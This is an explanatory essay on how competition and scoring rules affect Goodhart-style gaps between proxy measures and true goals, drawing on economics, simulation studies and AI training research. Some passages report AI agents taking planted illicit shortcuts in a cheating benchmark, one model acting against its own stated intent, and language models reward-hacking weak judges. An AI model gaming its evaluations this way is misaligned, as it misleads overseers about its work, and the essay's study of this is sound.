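# Competing on a proxy: how aiming to beat rivals changes the gap between a measure and the goal behind it

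## Proxies, true objectives and scoring against rivals

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for something people want but cannot easily measure. Schools want pupils to gain knowledge, and use exam marks to judge whether they have. Universities want good research, and count publications. A company training an AI model wants helpful answers, and relies on a program to score them. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how such measures go wrong once people or machines work to raise them. They agree less on whether it matters that those people or machines are also competing with one another. For example, a pupil may need only to pass an exam, or may need to outscore the whole class on the same exam to win a single scholarship. The dispute is over whether competing for the scholarship drives marks further from knowledge than trying to pass does.

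The *true objective* is what the designer, user or society wants from the agents, which are the people, organisations or programs being scored. For a hospital, it is the health of its patients. The *proxy* is the measurable score used in its place, such as the number of patients the hospital treats. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gives two practical reasons why they differ. A score that settles a competition has to be available in time, so a journal accepts a paper before anyone can know whether its result will replicate. The score also has to be produced with limited resources, so an exam has a limited number of questions. In software, a set of automatic tests covers only some of what a program should do, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an evaluator can misjudge the requirements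 it does cover.

The *proxy gap* is the difference between how well an agent does on the proxy and how well it does on the true objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Their example is judging whether someone is a good scientist. There is no formula for this, so institutions look at the impact of a scientist's work, and because impact is also hard to measure, they count citations. A researcher with many citations but few valuable findings has a large proxy gap.

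The gap can widen even when everyone benefits. If a change of method raises the proxy by 3 and true value by 1, the gap grows by 2, but everyone is still better off. The harmful case is a *mistaken change*, a change of behaviour that improves an agent's proxy score or standing but lowers the true objective. For example, the authorities in Hanoi once paid rat catchers for every tail they handed in. As the University of Bonn (2023) recounts, people soon saw live rats without tails, which the catchers had presumably released to breed, and some entrepreneurs set up rat farms. The supply of rats rose along with the number of tails handed in.

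The formal counterpart in computer science is hackability. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is *hackable* if some policy, or way of behaving, scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. The definition needs only the two rankings, so it can be used for citations and scientific worth, which share no common unit. It establishes that a mistaken change of policy exists, but whether an agent will find and make that change depends partly on incentives.

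*Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not raise the true objective, whether deliberately or not. Deliberate gaming is easy to find in current AI systems. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments, left illicit shortcuts within reach, and recorded how often the agents tried to take them. Cheating rates, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, an older model, Claude Opus 5, stated that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next step. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the rates measure the agents' propensity to cheat, not how often they cheat in ordinary work.

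A less familiar kind of gaming happens without intent. If a process generates many answers and keeps those with the highest scores, it also keeps some that score well only because the evaluator made an error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that this selection alone can make a rare error common, even if nothing in the system represents the evaluator's weakness.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

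The general warning about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The standard example is teaching to the test, which *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) uses to introduce a pattern that researchers have also described in ecology and machine learning. The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar warning, adding that a measure tends to corrupt the social process it was meant to monitor once decisions depend on it.

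*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce the collapse. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates each with height and basketball.

- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for the error in it, so the winner tends to be worse than the score suggests. Height helps in basketball, yet the best player in 2018 stood 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well.
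- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held among ordinary cases may no longer hold. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal go together, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal. Someone who wants to be taller, notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball will not grow.
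- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that somebody else is selecting on the proxy. Aspiring professionals may simply lie about their height.

The regressional variant can occur without bad behaviour, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it affects every inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law *weak* when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and *strong* when it does harm. In their model, the discrepancy between measure and goal is independent of the goal, and the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution), that correlation turns negative, and past some point a higher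 score is a sign of a worse candidate. This matters for contests because they select top scorers.

None of the four variants, however, is about rivalry between the agents. The adversary in adversarial Goodhart opposes the *regulator*, the party that chooses the measure and acts on it, and a job applicant can lie about height even without rivals. Manheim and Garrabrant largely left the dynamics among many agents for later work. Manheim took them up in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and showed that several agents can cause a failure that none would cause alone. In one case, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other by fixed rules until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. Neither program was trying to beat the other, so this was not competition on a proxy either. Whether agents are competing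 in that sense depends on what determines their rewards.

### Four ways to score an agent

Let M₁ be agent 1's proxy score and M₂ its rival's. A designer can turn these scores into a reward for agent 1 in at least four ways.

| What agent 1 aims at | Reward to agent 1 | Type of objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a threshold c | 1 if M₁ ≥ c, otherwise 0 | Absolute |
| Maximising its own score | M₁ | Absolute |
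| Maximising its margin over the rival | M₁ − M₂ | Relative |
| Finishing first | 1 if M₁ > M₂, ½ if M₁ = M₂, 0 if M₁ < M₂ | Relative |

An *absolute objective* depends only on the agent's own score, and a *relative objective* depends on how that score compares with rivals' scores. With more than one rival, M₂ is the highest rival score, and agents that tie for first share the prize equally. *Competitive pressure* is how much an agent's reward or survival depends on its standing among rivals, and it includes the number of rivals.

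Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in 1955 for decisions that aim at a threshold. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes an agent that looks for an option that meets an aspiration level and does not optimise beyond it. A driving test sets a threshold of this kind, because a better drive doesn't earn a better licence. Piecework pays a fixed sum per item, so it rewards the worker's own score without limit. Promotion contests reward finishing first. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), the classic economic analysis of pay by rank, compares it with pay by individual output.

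In the board game Go, maximising the margin of victory can lead to different moves from maximising the chance of winning. The player with more points wins, even if the lead is only half a point. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that the program maximises its probability of winning, not the size of its lead, as VentureBeat reported in *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes what may go wrong when a program maximises its lead instead, since a small chance of an enormous win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. For example, one move might win by 40 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise lose by 5, for an expected margin of 8.5.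 Another might win by half a point with probability 0.9 and otherwise lose by half a point, for an expected margin of 0.4. An agent that maximises expected margin would choose the first move, which loses 70% of the time.

In Go the true objective is to win, and the margin is only a proxy for it. In *Leela Zero Score* (2022), Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues trained a Go program on a 9×9 board to predict the score difference instead of the winner, then had it play fifteen games against a strong amateur. It lost fourteen. Several times, in balanced positions, the program tried to enlarge its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it lost the game as a result. Its training had also stalled early, so we can't attribute all of its weakness to overreaching. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a compromise used in another program, KataGo. Its reward is +1 for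 a win and −1 for a loss, plus a smaller term for the score difference that flattens out when the difference is large, so that remote chances of a huge lead count for little.

### An honest change and a gaming change

The scoring rule can decide whether an agent benefits from gaming, as a small example shows. Two agents both start with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 10, so the proxy gap is zero. Each must make one of two changes, neither of which takes any effort or resources. The honest change adds 1 to both the proxy and true value. The gaming change adds 2 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from true value. An honest agent ends at 11 on both, with no gap. A gaming agent ends with a proxy score of 12 and a true value of 9, a gap of 3, and has made a mistaken change in the sense above.

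With a threshold of 11, either change is enough. The agent gets the same reward both ways, so it has no reason to prefer gaming, and even a slight preference for honest work would lead it to work honestly.

The designer now offers a prize of 1 to the agent with the higher proxy score and splits it if they tie. The table shows agent 1's share of the prize, followed by the true values of agents 1 and 2.

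| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 games |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | ½ (11 and 11) | 0 (11 and 9) |
| Agent 1 games | 1 (9 and 11) | ½ (9 and 9) |

Gaming raises agent 1's share of the prize from ½ to 1 if agent 2 is honest, and from 0 to ½ if agent 2 games. Gaming is therefore better whatever the rival does, and agent 2 faces the same choice, so both game. They split the prize, as they would have if both had stayed honest, but each ends at a true value of 9 instead of 11, so the designer loses 4 units of true value. Rewarding the margin has the same result, since gaming improves an agent's margin by 1 whether or not the rival games.

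An agent can have reason to game the proxy even without a rival. If a single agent is told to get its proxy score as high as possible, it will choose the gaming change, which brings the score to 12, over the honest one, which brings it to 11. It would do the same if the designer rewarded it for each point. The move from a threshold to a prize introduced a rival and also made every extra point potentially valuable, so the damage can't be attributed to rivalry alone. A threshold can also lead to gaming, because if it is raised from 11 to 12, only the gaming change reaches it.

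Real thresholds, such as the four-hour waiting limit in English emergency departments, bear this out. Edwards and Black (2023) describe how hospitals may move patients to potentially unsuitable accommodation just before the limit runs out. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* adds that when reported figures meet a target, neither government nor the public can tell genuine success from gaming. A similar problem arises when a single agent trains on a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage, without reference to any opponent, as the fall in the agent's true reward from its peak to its level at full optimisation pressure.

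Researchers disagree about the role of rivalry. Braganza argues that competition corrupts the measures it relies on, because any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors, and the pressure to keep up can prevent them from pursuing even a goal they all share. Others attribute the gap between measure and goal to the measure itself. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), for example, the gap widens with optimisation pressure whatever the agents intend. On that account, a rival is at most one more source of pressure. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) supports a more hopeful view, proving that rivalry among AI systems with different flaws can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would, provided that some weighted mixture of the systems' aims comes close to the user's own.

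## The view that competition corrupts the measure it uses

Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, concludes that competition corrupts its own measures. This conclusion covers every competitive system that society maintains for a wider purpose, whether the prize is a research post, a hospital budget or market share. The 2022 journal version has a more neutral title, tests the model further and accepts that contests need proxies.

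Competition can turn people towards a proxy in two ways. They may change how they work because they want to win. Even if nobody changes how they work, people whose habits score well may get the posts, train the next generation and pass those habits on. Braganza's model combines the two ways. The second, selection, comes from an earlier simulation of scientific research.

### How bad practice spreads without bad intent

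Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats. The laboratories differ in effort, *e*, which measures the rigour of their methods from 1 to 100. Rigour takes time, so the probability that a laboratory starts a new study at each time step falls as effort rises, according to h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory's *power*, W, is its probability of confirming a true hypothesis. It wrongly confirms a false one with probability α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e), so more effort means fewer false positives. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table shows what these equations imply over 100 time steps for laboratories with a power of 0.8.

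| Effort | Studies started | False-positive rate | Papers published | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 8 | 60 |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as many papers. It also makes slightly more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses, but it adds about ten false findings for each extra true one. If a false finding does more than about a tenth as much harm as a true finding does good, the cut in effort does more harm than good overall.

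After each time step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one that has earned most from its publications, occasionally making small changes to the copy's methods. When effort could evolve, it fell and false findings increased. No laboratory has to decide to be careless for this to happen. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew because long-necked animals had more offspring, not because giraffes stretched.

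Adding replication to the model slowed the fall in effort but did not stop it. Effort still fell to the bottom when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what a new finding earned. To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a simpler version without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could earn more on average, but a few careless ones escaped a failed replication by luck and earned the most. The full model copies the highest-earning laboratory out of ten, so the methods of the lucky careless ones kept spreading. Rivalry therefore matters in its own right, because a rule that rewarded methods for their average earnings could favour careful work under the same conditions.

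Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and confirmed the main results. They also found that the original program ignored each laboratory's own replication rate in the runs where that rate could evolve. With this coding error fixed, replications grew to nearly all research by about step 730,000, because journals in the model accept every replication and careless replications are quick to do. Careless new work then became even more rewarding, and replication declined. The false-positive rate again ended near 0.67, the value shown in the table for minimum effort.

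We can learn less from the simulation about how fierce competition must be to corrupt the measure, because Smaldino and McElreath always drew ten laboratories and did not try a rule that spared every laboratory above a fixed standard. They call their picture somewhat pessimistic, because many hiring committees do try to judge quality. They also collected 44 reviews of research published between 1960 and 2011, in which the average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not improve over time. That fits a system that keeps rewarding weak methods, but the simulation produces steady decline rather than stagnation, so something may be holding the decline back in practice.

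### Braganza's model of competing agents

Braganza's model adds a possible source of that restraint, the agents' wish to serve the true objective. It represents the proxy and the true objective as two axes in a plane, separated by an angle γ. The value i = cos γ measures how much good an agent does by working purely for the proxy. If the axes coincide, i is 1 and the proxy is perfect. At 45°, i is about 0.7, at 90° it is zero, and beyond 90° working purely for the proxy does harm.

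An agent's practice, meaning its habitual way of working, is a direction in this plane at an angle θ from the proxy axis. Its effort e is the distance it travels in that direction. This gives

proxy value = e cos θ

goal value = e cos(γ − θ)

Suppose γ is 45° and effort is 10. A practice aimed at the true objective (θ = 45°) yields a goal value of 10 and a proxy value of 7.1. A practice aimed at the proxy (θ = 0°) yields a goal value of 7.1 and a proxy value of 10. To match that proxy value, the goal-oriented agent would have to raise its effort to 14.1. This would double its cost of effort, which grows with the square of effort in the model.

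Competition, c, is the fraction of agents who lose. At c = 0.9, only the agents with the top tenth of proxy scores win. The *survival threshold*, the score that separates winners from losers, rises when everyone works harder, so each agent's objective is relative to how the others score.

Each time step has two phases. In the decision phase, agents take turns to adjust their effort so as to maximise

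U = g × (goal value) + P(proxy value − survival threshold) − e²/t

Here g is the strength of the agent's own wish to serve the true objective, and t is its talent, which makes effort less burdensome. The function P describes how an agent feels about being above or below the threshold. Braganza takes it from prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gains and losses. Falling short of the threshold hurts 2.25 times as much as clearing it by the same distance pleases, and each further unit of distance matters less than the one before.

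In the evolution phase, losers risk elimination, with a probability of 10% per step in the main runs. A newcomer replaces each eliminated agent and inherits a randomly chosen winner's practice angle, with a random error of a couple of degrees. Newcomers do not inherit talent, so although competition keeps talented agents in the system, only the shift in practice angle towards the proxy builds up over generations.

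Over 100 time steps, moderate competition helps considerably by making agents work harder and removing some of the less talented. Very intense competition reduces effort, because agents far below the threshold gain little from trying harder and give up. Agents with goal-oriented practices are especially likely to give up, even if they are talented, because they need more effort to gain each point on the proxy. Some of the losers contribute more to the true objective than many of the winners. Effort peaks at intermediate competition, and agents split into those who work hard and those who give up, a pattern that resembles what economists have found in experimental contests.

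The two versions of the paper differ on how much competition is best. In the 2019 version, with the angle γ at 45° and a moderate intrinsic motive (g = 1), Braganza found that goal performance stopped improving at a competition level of c ≈ 0.4, while proxy performance peaked at 0.6. The journal version starts with the same angle and no intrinsic motive, and there both measures peak near 0.6. At 90° the proxy still peaks at about 0.6, but goal performance is best under much weaker competition. Someone who chose the level of competition that maximized the proxy would therefore set it far too high if the proxy were poor, but might do little harm if it were fairly good.

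### Lock-in, and what it concedes to critics

Braganza also ran the model for 10,000 steps, with γ at 45° and g at 1. Practices turned towards the proxy but stopped short of it. Agents who turned too far got little satisfaction from their contribution to the true objective, so they put in less effort and lost to agents who still cared about their work.

The stopping point was similar at every level of competition tested, from c = 0.1 to c = 0.9. It depended on the angle between the proxy and the goal and on the strength of the intrinsic motive. Agents reached it sooner when competition was stronger. Changing the number of agents from 10 to 500 affected only how much the results varied between runs.

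This supports much of the case for blaming the measure, but with limits. If the quality of the proxy and the motives of the agents decide where practices end up, then reducing competition only delays the corruption. But practices in the main version change only when a newcomer replaces a loser, so they would not drift without competition, and comparing mild with severe competition does not show what happens without any. The same final practices can also yield different amounts of value. Once practices had settled, performance on the true objective was highest at c ≈ 0.2, because stronger competition discouraged agents and reduced their total effort. If a system never settles, speed matters too, because slower drift gives institutions more time to spot a bad practice and repair the measure.

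Braganza calls the settled state *lock-in*. The agents value the true objective and know how little they contribute to it, yet competition keeps them working for the proxy. If only one agent returns to pursuing the true objective, it falls behind its rivals and the system stays the same. On this account, a similar trap keeps the journal impact factor and standardised school tests in use despite widespread dissatisfaction.

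Braganza also gives reasons from outside the simulation why people find it hard to leave. Past winners often decide what counts as success, as when successful scientists choose whom to hire, and they have little reason to question the measure by which they succeeded. Loyalty can also favour the corrupt option. The head of a laboratory who rejects a questionable method may lose the grant that pays the staff. The harm to the staff is immediate and certain, while the harm the method does to science is distant and hard to see. A company misled by its own bad measures may go bankrupt, but there is no rival system ready to replace academia or the market as a whole.

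Three remedies follow from the model: improving the proxy, strengthening people's own commitment to the goal, or weakening the competition. Where a better measure would cost too much, Braganza suggests partial lotteries, which would make the reward depend less on the proxy.

### Failures that take several agents

Lock-in is a collective problem, which Manheim places in a wider class of multi-agent failures. He defines these as cases in which an agent that could otherwise do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, and he divides them into five types.

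*Accidental steering* occurs when agents jointly push a system past the point where the measure still tracks the goal. Fishing crews in separate regions may each see plenty of fish nearby until their combined catch exceeds a limit and the whole population collapses. In one of Manheim's toy models, value is a + X when the agents' total activity X is at or below a limit T, and a − X when it is above T. With a = 20 and T = 10, three agents who contribute 3 each produce a value of 29, and a fourth contributing 3 lowers it to 8. These agents are collaborating but cannot see what the others are doing. Manheim counts both the bad-science simulation and an early version of Braganza's model as examples of accidental steering.

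In a *coordination failure*, agents with compatible goals waste resources by getting in one another's way. Suppose researchers divide a fixed fund in proportion to what each spends on applying for it. If they all double their spending, every share stays the same and everyone has less left for research. Competition over relative standing alone causes this loss, which would occur even if the fund went to excellent projects.

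The remaining types involve an opponent and a victim. *Adversarial optimisation* means exploiting the gaps in another agent's model of the world, as a chess program does when it chooses openings that its opponent plays badly. *Input spoofing and filtering* means planting false evidence or hiding true evidence, as a seller does by posting fake reviews or discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving real ones. In *goal co-option*, an attacker gains control of the system the victim runs on and alters the victim's reward function or the labels it learns from.

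Rivals have an obvious motive to fake reviews or attack one another's models, but vandals and thieves may have motives too. The classification therefore supports a weaker claim than Braganza's, namely that a measure that works for one agent can fail when several act on it. Manheim considers the list conceptually complete, but notes that it mainly covers failures between two parties and that larger groups may produce others. In an earlier forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he was unsure whether the types covered every case and whether they overlapped.

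### Which results depend on the assumptions

The two simulations can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but they do not measure how strong the effect of competition is in a real contest. Experiments on language-model agents and studies of hospitals, laboratories and firms address that question more directly.

Both models assume that some practices raise the proxy at the expense of the true objective, and that newcomers inherit the practices of the successful. The drift towards the proxy follows almost directly from these assumptions, which Braganza regards as nearly self-evident. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, and metrics that people can exploit to get through them, are enough for scientific methods to decline. But where good work is also the quickest way to score well, the same selection would spread good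 work.

The case for moderate competition depends on the shape of the function P. When Braganza made P a straight line and also changed the rule for choosing winners, agents no longer split into strivers and dropouts, and the peak at intermediate competition disappeared. Stronger competition still sped up the corruption, and the intrinsic motive still stopped it short of the proxy.

Another change to the model is harder to reconcile with the view that competition corrupts. In the main version, agents choose how hard to work but inherit how they work. When Braganza let them choose both, practices settled almost immediately and the level of competition hardly mattered. The final practice angle was about twice as large, which means less corruption. People who care about the goal and can freely change their methods seem to resist competitive pressure much better than people who copy their predecessors.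 Braganza expects real systems to fall between the two versions.

This resistance requires agents who know the true goal and care about it. Braganza treats g as the product of how much an agent values the goal and how well it understands its work's effect on that goal. A doctor can often see whether a patient recovers, but a lender may never learn who bears the cost of a risky loan. Without any such motive, selection shifts practices until they serve only the proxy. Braganza warns that AI systems may lack the moral constraints that hold people back, so using them to pursue a poor proxy could make the corruption worse.

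The model also reduces every contest to a single score, but real contests often interlock. Authors compete for space in journals, and journals compete with one another. If both gain from sensational findings, the two contests make each other worse. But interlocking contests can also correct each other. Profit, for instance, reflects both what customers will pay and what production costs. Braganza accepts the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets gather such information far better than central planners, but denies that this makes profit a reliable measure of welfare.

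*The natural selection of good science* (2020) replies to Smaldino and McElreath. In their simulation, every laboratory draws new hypotheses from the same pool, in which one in ten is true. The reply adds theory, which helps researchers tell strong hypotheses from weak ones before testing them. In its mathematical analysis, replication and theory together can sustain good science under pressure to publish, but replication alone cannot. Bad science evolves only where theoretical tools do not yet exist or researchers don't use them. Part of the reason may be that carelessness gives laboratories less of an advantage when more of their hypotheses are true. Under the original equations, if half of all new hypotheses were true, the laboratory with effort 15 would publish about 1.4 times as many papers as the one with effort 75, instead of 2.5 times as many.

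## The view that the measure is at fault, not the rivalry

In Braganza's model, the quality of the proxy and the agents' own motives determined where practices settled, and fiercer competition mainly made them settle sooner. Critics can go further and argue that rivalry has no separate effect, because an agent would do the same things to raise its own score on a flawed measure as it would to beat a rival.

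The argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose agent 1 chooses an action *a* to maximise its expected margin over a rival:

E[M₁(a) − M₂] = E[M₁(a)] − E[M₂]

If agent 1 cannot affect its rival's score, E[M₂] is the same for every action, so the action with the largest expected margin is also the one with the highest expected score. This is true whatever the rival's average score, even when luck affects the scores. It is also true with many rivals if M₂ is the best score among them. A school that tells its teachers to beat the neighbouring school's exam average by as much as possible should get the same lessons as one that asks them for the highest average they can manage.

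### Effort goes to what the employer measures

Economists have derived this kind of distortion for a single worker with no rival. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, and how burdensome the worker finds the work depends only on the total attention given. The worker is content to do a certain amount for a fixed wage, and will divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

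Holmstrom and Milgrom give the case of a builder working on someone's home. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder is content to work eight hours a day, and the value of the job is the hours of careful work multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, a builder who spends four hours on each produces a value of 16. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, only the hours spent on speed earn extra. The builder then moves every hour to speed, works slightly longer than before, and produces a value of zero. They prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract of the kind they study has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

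They use the same reasoning to explain a pattern in fast-food chains. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant, so a strong reward for current sales is less likely to make the franchisee neglect it. The model's remedy, like this explanation, concerns what the company can measure. Where a company can separate the tasks, the model recommends giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

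Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to an AI agent with limited effort and an evaluator that covers only some aspects of quality. They prove that the agent will put too little effort into the aspects the evaluator leaves out. For example, suppose two aspects matter equally, only one is scored, and quality grows with the square root of effort. An agent driven half by the score and half by the true objective splits its effort 80 to 20 in favour of the scored aspect, instead of 50 to 50, and produces about 5% less true value than it could have.

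Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. If an evaluator covered five aspects per tool, its coverage would fall from at most 91% to at most 10%. But the proof compares the agent with an ideal allocation of effort. An agent can fall short of that ideal and still be better than it was before training, so the proof does not establish that optimising the proxy makes the agent worse.

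### True performance can fall without an opponent

Evidence of an actual decline comes from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which trained single agents in small simulated worlds and paired each true reward with a series of less and less similar proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. The explanation is geometric and resembles Braganza's angle between proxy and goal. All the behaviours open to the agent form a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the two directions are less than 90° apart, moving towards the proxy at first also improves the true reward. Once the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can only improve the proxy further by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

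A designer who knows how far apart the two directions could be can stop training early enough to rule out a fall. This worked every time in the experiments, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

Language models show a similar rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to score answers against a checklist. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that played no part in the training graded the model on a separate benchmark. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the weaker judge's score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%.

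Training in these runs was group-relative, with each answer earning credit by comparison with 15 others from the same model, so the runs do not isolate an absolute objective. But Yang and colleagues also tried hiding a random 30% or 50% of the checklist at each step while still comparing answers. Changing only the measure in this way recovered part of the loss. Late in training, the stronger judge gave an average science score of about 57%, compared with 50% without the change.

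Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on one system and its measure. A designer fits the proxy to *n* comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and then optimises the system until it has moved a distance *d* from its original behaviour. The gain in true quality can be no larger than

s √(2 × min{d, log(1 + 2pn)})

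where *s* is the spread of true quality among possible answers and *p* is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data from 3.9s to 5.4s, an improvement of only 38%. Pushing the system further than the data can support brings no more guaranteed benefit and risks doing harm. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, and a large model standing in for human judges, a curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Rivals might push *d* higher, but they cannot raise the ceiling set by the data.

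How hard an agent optimises still matters. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than one acting with no information about the goal, unless the proxy is astronomically detailed. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy does better than the status quo, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. The kind of error matters too. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, an evaluator that marks every answer five points too high creates a proxy gap but does no damage, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

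Rivalry could therefore do harm by making agents try harder to score well on a measure whose errors they can exploit. Those who blame the measure can accept this, since a lone agent with an equally strong incentive would try just as hard. A fair test of whether rivalry itself does harm has to hold the strength of the incentive constant.

### A prize and a payment per point

The earlier two-agent example allows such a test. Gaming raises the proxy by 2, compared with 1 for honest work, but produces 2 fewer units of true value. If each agent also cares about the true value it produces, at *w* per unit, the lost true value lowers its payoff by 2*w*.

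If the designer pays *b* for each proxy point, gaming earns the agent an extra *b*, and the agent games when *b* is greater than 2*w*. If the designer instead offers a prize of *K* to the top scorer, gaming raises the agent's expected winnings by *K*/2, whatever the rival does. When *b* = *K*/2, the agent has the same incentive to game under either scheme, so a payment per point can produce the same gaming without a rival.

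The match depends on how much more the gaming change adds to the proxy than the honest change does. Suppose the gaming change adds only 1.01, so that it beats the honest change by 0.01 instead of 1, and its effect on true value stays the same.

| Reward | Extra reward for gaming, lead of 1 | Extra reward for gaming, lead of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| b per proxy point | b | 0.01b |
| Prize of K | K/2 | K/2 |

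With K = 10, b = 5 and w = 1, gaming costs the agent 2. When the lead is 1, both schemes offer an extra 5 and both lead to gaming. When the lead is 0.01, the payment per point offers only an extra 0.05, so the agent stays honest. The prize still offers an extra 5, so both agents game and the designer loses 4 units of true value. A payment per point would have to exceed 200 to cause the same loss.

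When reward depends on rank, even a trivial lead earns all of it, and so far this is the clearest harm that the measure alone does not explain. A fixed threshold can produce a similar jump in reward, and Lazear and Rosen observe that a fixed standard can give a worker the same incentive as a rival. But a threshold of 15 doesn't tempt an agent that can reach only 11 or 12. A rival of similar ability sets a threshold close to the agent's own level, whatever that level is.

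### How luck softens the contest

Real scores usually include some luck, so a tiny lead doesn't guarantee the prize. The next table shows the extra reward for gaming when the prize is 10 and each agent's score includes independent, normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ.

| Luck (σ) | Extra reward, lead of 1 | Extra reward, lead of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.6 |
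| 0.1 | 5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.03 |

Gaming lowers the agent's payoff by 2, so it is worthwhile for a lead of 0.01 only when luck is very small. For a lead of 1, it is worthwhile in every row.

Lazear and Rosen's model gives the general rule. Two workers choose how much to invest in their skill, μ, at a cost C(μ), and luck then raises or lowers their output. In equilibrium each invests until

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

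The left side is the cost of one more unit of average output. On the right, W₁ − W₂ is the winner's prize minus the loser's, and g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck. For normally distributed luck, g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. With σ = 1, a prize difference of 10 works like a payment of about 2.8 per point, and a lead of 0.01 is worth about 0.028, as in the table. The payment that matches the prize is now K × g(0) instead of K/2.

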